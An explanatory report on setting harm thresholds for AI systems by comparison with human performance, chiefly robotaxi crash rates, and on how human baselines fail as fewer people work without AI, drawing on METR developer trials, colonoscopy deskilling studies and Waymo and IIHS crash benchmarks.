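# Setting AI Harm Thresholds When Human Performance Can No Longer Be Measured

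## What it means to set a harm threshold by human performance

A harm threshold is the highest rate or probability of a stated harm at which people may use a system. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes over work that people used to do, such as driving a taxi or reading a medical scan, regulators and developers often base the threshold on human performance, so the system may go into service if it does no more harm than those people did. This approach requires enough people still doing the task without AI help to measure their performance, and a successful AI system reduces their number.

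Engineers and lawmakers have debated how to set harm thresholds by human performance most fully for driving. In a hypothetical city, human drivers cause 4.0 injury crashes per million miles. The city's regulator requires robotaxis (self-driving taxis) to cause 20% fewer, so their harm threshold is 3.2 injury crashes per million miles.

### Exposure, the human baseline and the counterfactual

The figure of 3.2 is a count of harm divided by exposure. The harm here is crashes that injure somebody, and exposure is the amount of activity over which the regulator counts harm, such as miles driven or scans read. The unit of exposure can change which group looks safer. Goodall (2021) compared American buses with passenger cars in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*. Buses had 408 police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles and cars had 214, but per 100 million hours buses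 had 4,655 and cars had 5,946. The order reverses because buses average about 11 miles an hour and cars about 28. Goodall advises using vehicle-miles and vehicle-hours together. A fleet could lower its crash rate per mile by keeping to empty freeways, or its rate per hour by idling in parking lots.

The human baseline is the rate of harm when humans do the same task under the same conditions. In the example city it is 4.0. The national average, though easiest to find, usually doesn't reflect the same conditions, and *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against generic national fatality statistics for this reason. Respondents repeatedly raised the point when the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that advise on law reform, consulted on automated vehicles for their joint report of January 2022. Some said that an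 automated bus should be compared with other buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole, and that automated motorway driving should be compared with motorway driving. British insurers wanted a comparison with the safest new cars, those with advanced driver assistance.

A human baseline is a measured rate. The counterfactual is what would have happened if nobody had used the AI system, and nobody can observe it directly. The human baseline is a fair estimate of the counterfactual for a passenger who would otherwise have driven the same streets, but a poor one for a passenger who would have taken the bus or stayed at home.

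### Relative and absolute thresholds

The example city uses a relative threshold, which takes its value from the human baseline:

AI rate ≤ c × human rate

An absolute threshold does without the humans:

AI rate ≤ a fixed number

Older safety-critical industries have many absolute thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation guidance under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. It also cites the British nuclear regulator, which considers a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Unlike these limits, which stay fixed until someone revises them, a relative threshold moves whenever the human rate does.

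The multiplier c sets how the AI system must compare with the humans. The system must match them if c is 1, must beat them if c is below 1, and may be somewhat worse if c is above 1. The example city demands a 20% improvement, so c = 0.8. Respondents to the British consultation proposed improvements of 5%, 20% and 75%, which in the example city would mean thresholds of 3.8, 3.2 and 1.0 injury crashes per million miles. Multiplying by c also scales any error in the baseline. If the city's drivers really cause 5.0 injury crashes per million miles but poor records show only 4.0, the threshold would be 3.2 when it should have been 4.0.

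Much of the dispute over "how safe is safe enough" is about c. The argument for keeping it close to 1 is that delay leads to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good*, a modelling study from the American policy research organisation RAND, compared admitting automated vehicles once they are 10% better than the average driver (c = 0.9) with waiting for much safer ones. The Law Commissions cite the study for the argument that early entry saves some lives immediately and many more later, as the technology improves. An earlier RAND essay, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), raised the possibility that c might exceed 1 for a time, with more crashes at first in return for earlier deployment and benefits such as freeing people to do other things on the road. Throughout the Law Commissions' project in Britain, nobody argued that economic or social benefits would justify more road injuries.

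Public opinion is on the other side. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews survey evidence that people want automated vehicles to be substantially safer than human drivers before they accept them. In one survey that Goodall discusses, of 499 residents of Tianjin in China, half accepted a death rate of 0.20 per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028 from automated ones, 86% lower. The survey's designers concluded that the public would tolerate vehicles 75 to 80% safer than human drivers and broadly accept vehicles 99% safer. Those percentages are unreliable because the questionnaire listed American crash rates at about a quarter of their true level, but respondents clearly preferred a stricter limit for machines.

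RAND's 2016 essay also points out that a maker required only to match human safety may stop improving once it does. Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested to the Law Commissions that c should fall on a schedule, with systems required to be 5% better than humans at first and another 5% better every other year. After ten years c would be about 0.7, and the example city's threshold would have fallen from 3.8 to about 2.8 if its human drivers had stayed the same.

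### Which human?

The standard "as safe as a human driver" doesn't specify which driver. It usually means the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, distracted or disqualified from driving. Goodall describes an automated vehicle that only matches this average as "somewhere between drunk and sober".

To estimate how much better driving behaviour reduces crashes, Goodall used an American study that had recorded more than 3,500 volunteers driving their own cars for some 30 million miles. Analysts had coded samples of ordinary driving as well as crashes, so Goodall could compare how common each habit was in both. Driving that was sober, rested, attentive and cautious, which Goodall calls model driving, made up 18.7% of the ordinary samples but only 12.3% of the crashes. Dividing the second share by the first gives 0.66, so model drivers crash about a third less often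 than drivers in general, or 13.5 times per million miles instead of 20.2. Attention accounts for nearly all of the difference. The rate is also 13.5 for attentive driving alone, but 20.1 for sober driving alone. However, the count includes low-speed bumps that damage nothing, and alcohol may well matter more in crashes that injure people.

The Law Commissions raised a simpler way to adjust the average: comparing automated vehicles only with people who may legally drive. A regulator would exclude deaths and injuries caused by drivers who were unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or over the alcohol limit. It would also have to exclude the miles those drivers covered, or the remaining rate would be too low, but ordinary crash records don't include that mileage.

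A stricter standard of human performance is that of the careful and competent driver. The standard comes from British law and describes how a person drives, without setting an accident rate. Such drivers cause very few accidents, but there is no agreed figure for how few. The European Union's approval rules for automated driving use a similar phrase, and *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) treats how to convert it into numbers as an open question.

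The strictest threshold is the performance of the best human, the driving equivalent of a hospital's most accurate radiologist. Many people seem to want this standard for automated vehicles. In a 2019 survey of 504 people that Goodall reviews, 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver, and most wanted automated vehicles to rank between the 95th and 99th percentile of drivers before going on public roads. This standard does not work as a crash rate. The recorded-driving study contains 1,148 crashes among 3,546 participants, so at least two-thirds of them had no crash, and a vehicle held to the 99th percentile might never be allowed one.

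The choice makes a large difference in the example city. The table follows Goodall in applying the one-third reduction to injuries and deaths as well as crashes.

| Human comparison | c | Threshold (injury crashes per million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Average driver, 20% better | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| The same driver, 20% better | 0.8 | 2.1 |
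| Average driver, 80% better | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Careful and competent driver | 1.0 | Low, but no agreed figure |
| Best drivers | 1.0 | Close to zero |

Matching a sober and attentive driver is a harder test than beating the average one by 20%, even though "as safe as" sounds weaker than "safer than". Anyone reading a claim that a system is "safer than a human" therefore needs to know how much safer, and than which human. Experts disagree about which standard to use. Of 89 responses to the British consultation, 24 favoured "safer than the average driver", 22 favoured "as safe as a competent and careful driver" and 5 favoured a driver who causes no at-fault accident. The other 38 wanted a variation on these or something else.

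### Why regulators and developers like the comparison

A harm threshold based on human performance is easy to understand. In a slide presentation, *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*, Marjory Blumenthal of RAND calls the human comparison "intuitive, sought-after" and rates it strong as a concept but weak in practice. She gives absolute goals the opposite rating. Regulators have used the human comparison despite its weakness in practice. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the United Nations rule on automated lane keeping and the European Union's rule on automated driving both use human performance as their baseline.

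The comparison also implies a modest moral requirement that replacing people should not make things worse. French transport law applied this requirement to machines well before robotaxis existed, under the name GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"). A new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one, which the safety-engineering article *Different Types of Risk Analysis* (2018) describes as "no more dangerous than what we have already for a similar function". A decree of 9 May 2003 made the principle binding on urban metros and tramways, according to guidance from the French transport safety service STRMTG, which calls it GAME (*équivalent* in place of *aussi bon*).

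"Overall" gives the designer some freedom, since a strength in one part of a system can offset a weakness in another. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) limits that freedom in two ways. Fewer accidents to individuals, such as a train striking a pedestrian, cannot offset a higher risk of derailments, collisions or fires. Nor can an operator take credit for drawing travellers off the roads, even though those travellers might otherwise have driven. STRMTG's reason is that such credit would lower the safety of future rail systems. The rule deliberately ignores the counterfactual and compares rail systems only with other rail systems.

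France now applies the principle to automated road transport too. Where a project relies on comparison with an existing system, STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2025) normally requires that system to be automated rather than human-driven, with at least two years in service and a good record. If no comparable system exists, the law accepts a dedicated safety study instead.

For cars, the more common version of the idea is a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated vehicles do less harm than human drivers. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes it as the criterion gaining the most attention and links it to a German government ethics commission's 2017 recommendations.

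A less high-minded reason to set the threshold by human performance is that officials can defend it more easily. A threshold of 3.2 injury crashes per million miles permits 32 in every ten million. An official who announced that 32 injury crashes were acceptable would have to explain why not 20, or none. Describing the same threshold as "a fifth fewer than human drivers" avoids that question, because the public already lives with the human figure.

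Setting a harm threshold by human performance gives partly false comfort. Courts prosecute and imprison drivers who kill through bad driving, so the public hardly accepts those deaths in the way the comparison assumes. The Law Commissions point out that a standard set at the human average would allow occasional collisions as bad as those drunk drivers cause, and would treat them as "an acceptable part of the enterprise". They concluded that the level of safety is a political choice for ministers to make and publish.

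An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. Goodall imagines an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians, and doubts that the net saving of 900 lives would make it acceptable. Koopman and Widen's safety criteria for autonomous vehicles include both a positive risk balance and, separately, protection against shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A regulator who agrees needs a human baseline for pedestrians and another for cyclists, each based on less data than the overall figure.

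### When almost nobody drives

Suppose that robotaxis come to do nearly all the driving in the example city. The rule still sets the limit at 0.8 times the human rate, but that rate now comes from a few people, who may be enthusiasts, owners of very old cars, or drivers who rely on software for most of the trip. It is therefore unclear what the limit of 3.2 should become.

The answer depends on the threshold's anchor, which is whatever the threshold is fixed to. There are five main candidates.

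- Current humans: the city keeps measuring the people who still drive and sets the threshold at 0.8 times their rate, whatever that turns out to be.
- Past humans: the city keeps the 4.0 it measured when most people drove, and the threshold stays at 3.2.
- A fixed number: the city adopts a limit, whether 3.2 or something stricter, and defends it without reference to any driver.
- A standard of conduct: the city asks whether a robotaxi behaved as a careful and competent driver would have, the approach of the UN and UK driving rules.
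- Another AI system: the city compares each new robotaxi with those already in service, much as some AI companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline.

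## How to tell when a human baseline is failing

A threshold tied to current human performance works only while the measured human rate describes ordinary people doing the ordinary task without AI. This can fail in five ways. Too few people may be left to measure, those left may be unrepresentative, they may have lost skill, they may be using AI without the regulator's knowledge, or the task or its surroundings may have changed. Each can cause baseline drift, a change in the measured human baseline that alters the threshold without anyone deciding to.

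### Too few people left to count

If human drivers in the example city cover 100 million miles a year, they have about 400 injury crashes, and one more or less barely changes the rate. If they cover only 1 million miles, the expected number is four. A fifth crash raises the measured rate from 4.0 to 5.0 per million miles and the threshold from 3.2 to 4.0, while a year with two crashes cuts the threshold to 1.6. Chance then moves the threshold by more than the 20% improvement the regulator chose. The small count also widens the confidence interval around the human rate.

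Human data runs short first for the rarest harms and the smallest groups. A city may still have enough human driving to estimate the rate of injury crashes but already have too little to estimate the rate of deaths, or of injuries to cyclists. A regulator who watches only total mileage will therefore notice the problem late.

Researchers who study software engineering already struggle to find engineers who work without AI. AI use is so widespread that Epoch AI, a research institute, had no unaided engineers for comparison when it estimated how long some AI-assisted work would have taken by hand. It used estimates from language models instead, which it describes as noisy. A regulator should treat that kind of substitution as a warning sign, because assessors are then estimating the human baseline rather than measuring it. Another sign is a threshold that jumps up one year and down the next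 without any change on the roads to explain it.

### The people left are unrepresentative

A baseline can also fail while data are plentiful. Suppose that the example city's average of 4.0 combines two groups of drivers. Cautious drivers cause 3 injury crashes per million miles and do 80% of the driving, and risky drivers cause 8 and do 20%:

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.0

Now suppose that the cautious drivers are quicker to switch to robotaxis, until they do only 30% of the remaining human driving:

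0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5

The threshold is 0.8 times the human rate. When safer drivers switch to AI first, the rate among the remaining human drivers rises from 4.0 to 6.5, so the threshold loosens from 3.2 to 5.2 even though no driver got worse. The threshold tightens if the risky drivers switch first.

| Who still drives | Cautious share of miles | Risky share of miles | Human rate | Threshold |
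|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Mostly risky drivers | 30% | 70% | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Only risky drivers | 0% | 100% | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Nearly all cautious drivers | 95% | 5% | 3.25 | 2.6 |
| Only cautious drivers | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 2.4 |

A robotaxi fleet with 3.0 injury crashes per million miles would pass or fail depending on who else had stopped driving.

The looser threshold could permit a lot of harm. When people do all of a city's 100 million miles of driving a year, they cause 400 injury crashes. If the risky drivers keep their 20 million miles, they account for 70% of human driving once robotaxis have taken over about 71 million of the cautious drivers' 80 million miles. Robotaxis that just met the limit of 5.2 injury crashes per million miles would cause about 371 crashes on the miles they took over, where the cautious drivers had caused 214. The city's total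 would rise from 400 to about 557, even though the fleet complied with a rule that it must be safer than humans. Even the original limit of 3.2 would allow a slight increase, to 414, because the robotaxis replaced safer-than-average drivers.

The clearest warning sign is that the average human crash rate changes while the rate within each group of drivers stays the same. To detect this, a regulator needs each group's crashes and mileage, but crash records don't include mileage. The ages of the remaining drivers and their cars, or the drivers' past insurance claims, are easier to track and would at least show that the mix of drivers was changing.

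### METR's experiments with software developers

In driving, it is unclear which group will leave first. There is some evidence from software, where METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble maintaining a comparison with unaided developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems.

METR's first experiment ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data) from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

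A second experiment began in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first experiment, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). AI had apparently gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up a little, although both intervals include no effect.

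METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of the developers and tasks missing from them. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed much of the work where developers expected AI to help most, and METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

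METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also put some developers off. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR judges that higher expectations of AI were the main reason, but it cannot say how much each factor contributed because it did not vary pay separately.

A participant in the first experiment also withheld tasks. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore also have been measured without some of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

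A reanalysis of the second experiment supports METR's view that the experiment underestimated the speed-up. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks were like those, including them would have raised the average, but nobody can calculate by how much because they never entered the experiment.

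METR measured speed, whereas a harm threshold is based on counts of harm. The same failure affects both, because who works without AI, and on which tasks, distorts any outcome researchers measure. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many cancers its radiologists miss without AI. If they withhold the hardest scans, as METR's developers withheld tasks, the unaided group will miss fewer cancers, and the hospital will hold its AI system to a stricter threshold than it intended. If the best radiologists refuse to take part, the threshold will be too loose. Refusals, missing types of work and unfinished unaided tasks are warning signs, and a regulator can only see them by recording them from the start.

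METR's later work relies less on unaided people. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how much faster AI made them, and the median answer was three times. METR warns against taking such answers at face value, since the developers in its first experiment had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. It also expects randomised trials to become more expensive as doing tasks without AI takes relatively more effort. By July 2026, developers' preference for AI had ruled out a randomised trial, according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher.

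The most recent experiment, METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), had no unaided group. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not withhold tasks they disliked. However, the result shows how much better one model is than the other, but not how either compares with a person working alone.

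### People lose skill

Even a large, representative group gives a misleading baseline if using AI has made its members worse at working without it. People who get used to AI help may practise less and pay less attention. If reliance on driving software raised the example city's human rate from 4.0 to 5.0, the threshold for robotaxis would loosen from 3.2 to 4.0.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to spot adenomas. The centres then used the AI only on some days, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compares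 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after.

The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the decrease remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

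If the doctors had lost skill, comparing their later colonoscopies with and without AI would overstate the AI's benefit. In those months, colonoscopies found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when doctors used AI and 22.4% when they didn't. Before the doctors had any AI, the rate was 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials of such systems may come from a weakened comparison group.

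But the before-and-after design can't show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the second period, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. The later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Regression to the mean may also have contributed, because rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as would happen if chance had raised those centres' rates in the first period.

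Another reason for doubt is that the doctors' rate with AI was also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. If they had only become worse at working alone, their rate with AI should have stayed near 28.4%. A change in patients or workload would have lowered both rates. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, with an average of 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after.

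A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is a different measure from the Polish one. The experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that rise almost disappears once the analysis adjusts for which doctor did each colonoscopy.

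The Norwegian trial is stronger in some ways, since its researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors after taking the AI away. But it doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a 24% drop in the odds of finding a polyp. AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may never have come to rely on it. More patients also had symptoms in the final period.

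Other evidence is thin or points the other way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better later performance from trainees who had learned with AI, but included only six endoscopists. An editorial on another colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also interprets the results as reassuring. Regulators therefore have good reason to check for skill loss, but not yet to assume that it has made a baseline unreliable. The sign to look for is a decline in the same people's unaided results on comparable cases, especially among those who use AI most, because a fall in the overall average could come from a change in patients or staff.

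### Supposedly unaided people are using AI

People may also use AI after researchers have told them not to. Most of the evidence comes from online behavioural research, in which people complete paid tasks on their own computers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which up to 24% of online workers used language models after being explicitly asked not to. In the paper's own pilot, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers were obviously machine-written, though copying or pasting alone doesn't prove AI use.

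The main study blocked pasting, added tests for automated software and hid an instruction in white text that only software would normally read. With these measures in place, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% (16 people) included the irrelevant word specified in the hidden text. Only two of those 16 had also scored badly on the software test. A few other participants gave identical, nonsensical answers after passing every check. The methods caught different people, so a low count from any one method is weak evidence that a group is unaided.

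Hidden use mixes two rates. If h is the share of supposedly unaided work that people do with AI, then

measured rate = (1 − h) × unaided rate + h × assisted rate

Suppose the example city's drivers cause 4.0 injury crashes per million miles on their own and 2.0 with driver-assistance software, and the software is on for a quarter of the miles the city records as manual. The measured rate is then 0.75 × 4.0 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 3.5, so the threshold becomes 2.8 instead of 3.2. If the software made people less safe, the threshold would be too loose. The same contamination can affect the AI-free control groups in studies of whether AI helps people cause harm, where it makes AI's contribution look smaller.

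Professionals under supervision may well break the rules less often than anonymous online workers, so the 24% figure shouldn't be applied to hospitals or roads. Warning signs that still apply there include disagreement between people's reports and logs or other checks, and unusually uniform work, since Rilla and colleagues note that language models' answers vary less than people's. Banning AI during a study also can't undo earlier exposure. Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that even brief use of a language model can hinder people's later unassisted performance.

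### The task or its surroundings have changed

A human baseline can fail when the same people start doing different work. Robotaxis in the example city might take over trips on dry, well-marked streets and leave people to drive in snow or on unmapped roads. The human rate would rise because the remaining miles were harder, and the regulator would use that higher rate to judge robotaxis that drove only the easy miles.

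Robotaxis could also make the streets safer for everyone else. Many crashes involve two vehicles, so a person surrounded by robotaxis that rarely hit anything may have fewer crashes without driving any better. The human crash rate would then fall, and robotaxis would face a stricter threshold because they had made the streets safer. A regulator might welcome the stricter threshold, but should choose it deliberately.

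AI can change which tasks people do. Some developers in METR's second experiment said they had begun choosing tasks to suit AI's strengths. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard for their data. Epoch AI similarly argues that engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. For such work, a human baseline would measure how people perform a task that nobody would have given them without AI.

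The unit of exposure can change as well. Kwa reports that developers in METR's first experiment wrote roughly 1.83 times as many lines of code per completed task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. If a regulator counted software faults per thousand lines, that 1.83-fold increase would lower the fault rate by 45% even if each task contained exactly as many faults as before. A change in lines per task, miles per trip or scans per patient is a sign that the unit no longer measures the same amount of work.

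A changed task is easy to mistake for lost skill, as the suspension of Poland's screening programme illustrates. Suppose people in the example city cause 2 injury crashes per million miles on easy streets and 6 on hard ones. When they drive equally on both, the average is 4.0. If robotaxis take over most of the easy driving, so that only a quarter of human miles are on easy streets, the average becomes 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.0. The increase is the same as in the earlier example, where drivers had lost skill. To tell the two apart, the regulator can apply the old mix of streets to the new rates, which gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.0. This matches the original average because only the mix has changed. If the drivers had become worse, the rates on easy and hard streets would have risen, and the adjusted average would have stayed above 4.0.

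## Measuring the human baseline and keeping it measurable

To tell worse drivers from harder streets, the example city needs crash and mileage records for each type of street. It can collect these records only while people still do much of the driving. Researchers who compare robotaxis with human drivers have already worked out most of the steps.

The largest comparison comes from the American robotaxi company Waymo. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo puts the human rate for the same areas at 3.77. By that comparison, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. They had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, so its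 own rate is close to a plain count, but the human rate is an estimate that depends heavily on how researchers calculate it.

### From police reports to a crash rate

Most human crash benchmarks start with police reports. Researchers take a state's crash database, keep the passenger vehicles that were in traffic in the relevant counties and on the relevant roads, and sort them by the worst injury in each crash. They then divide the counts by miles driven, which come from separate traffic estimates. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) uses this method for Waymo and describes several ways it can go wrong.

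One problem is a mismatch of units. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the matching human figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look nearly 80% more dangerous.

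The regulator also has to choose which severity of crash to measure, because a baseline for minor crashes is a poor substitute for a baseline for deaths. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) found that front-to-rear collisions made up 45–53% of police-reported freeway crashes but only 9–23% of fatal ones. Pedestrian and single-vehicle crashes accounted for more of the deaths. A system that rarely hit the car in front could pass a test based on all crashes and still do little to prevent fatal ones. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because even 271 million miles are too few for a statistical comparison.

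A change in reporting rules can also make a definition of harm unusable for comparing AI with humans. Until June 2025, American robotaxi companies had to report every crash that damaged property. Waymo (2025) explains in its data release notes that the new rule exempts some crashes with no injury and less than $1,000 of damage, but that companies must still report such crashes if only one vehicle was involved or the robotaxi did the striking. No human crash records follow that rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers. A regulator whose threshold covered minor crashes would have lost its human baseline for them, even though millions of people were still driving.

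### Matching roads, places and times

Robotaxis and people don't drive the same mix of roads. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* found injury-crash rates on surface streets to be 1.7 to 2.8 times those on freeways, so a benchmark that combined the two would be too strict for a robotaxi that stayed on surface streets. Crash rates vary as much by city. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

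Crash risk also varies between streets within a city. In the example city, people cause 6 injury crashes per million miles on hard streets and 2 on easy ones. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving on hard streets and the rest on easy ones, the fair human comparison is 5.0 and the threshold is 4.0 instead of 3.2. A fleet with a rate of 3.6 would pass only with this adjustment.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, made this adjustment for Waymo, their employer. They divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and worked out the human crash rate in each cell from 2022 police reports. They then averaged those rates, giving each cell a weight equal to its share of Waymo's mileage:

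adjusted human rate = sum of (Waymo miles in cell × human rate in cell) ÷ total Waymo miles

In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, an increase of 38%. The increase ranged from 10% for fatal crashes, with a confidence interval that includes zero, to 47% for crashes with serious injuries. The adjustment raised rates by 12% to 20% in Phoenix, and its effect in Los Angeles ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase.

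Adjusting for time of day changed the human rate less, by between −2% and +16%. Waymo's cars did 40.5% of their San Francisco driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., when crashes are generally more frequent, compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Chen and colleagues had to use mileage from 2016 for this adjustment, and they couldn't adjust for place and time together because no public source records human mileage by both.

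The adjustment also changes as a fleet grows. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, and the adjusted human rate was below the city average. Once the cars moved into the busier northeast, the adjusted human rate rose above the average, although nobody was driving any differently. A regulator can defend a threshold that moves like this, but should write the formula into the rule before the fleet expands.

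The adjustment hardly affects the conclusion for a fleet as far ahead as Waymo's. In the 2024 paper, it multiplied San Francisco's injury-crash rate by 1.38. If that figure still holds, removing the adjustment would lower the human rate from 6.71 to about 4.9 and Waymo's advantage in the city from 90% to 86%.

### Crashes that nobody reported

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of damage-only crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury rate upwards. If police hear of only 68% of injury crashes, the true number is the reported number divided by 0.68, which is 47% higher than the reported number.

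This correction changes Waymo's headline figure more than the choice of streets does. Without it, the human rate of 3.77 would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary by city and that its uncertainty is hard to calculate. The published confidence intervals do not include that uncertainty.

Police reports also miss many serious injuries. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study by San Francisco's health department, which compared police and hospital records and found that police reports omitted 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 28% of severely injured pedestrians and 33% of severely injured cyclists. Waymo does not correct its human rates of serious injuries or airbag deployments for underreporting, so those rates are probably too low.

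The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, adjusted the robotaxi data instead of the human police reports. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed robotaxi crashes that people wouldn't have reported. They read descriptions of 736 incidents involving highly automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would definitely or possibly have reported 22% of them to the police. On this count, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The judgements are subjective, and the method takes too much labour to continue as fleets grow.

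For injury crashes, the two methods agree closely overall and poorly city by city.

| Area | Human rate, Waymo | Robotaxi rate, Waymo | Reduction | Human rate, IIHS | Robotaxi rate, IIHS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 1.49 | 0.28 | 81% |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% | 1.33 | 0.25 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% | 1.27 | 0.31 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% | 1.73 | 0.39 | 77% |

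*Injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's figures run through June 2026 and include Austin and Atlanta in the total. The IIHS figures cover 2021–2024 and include Austin.*

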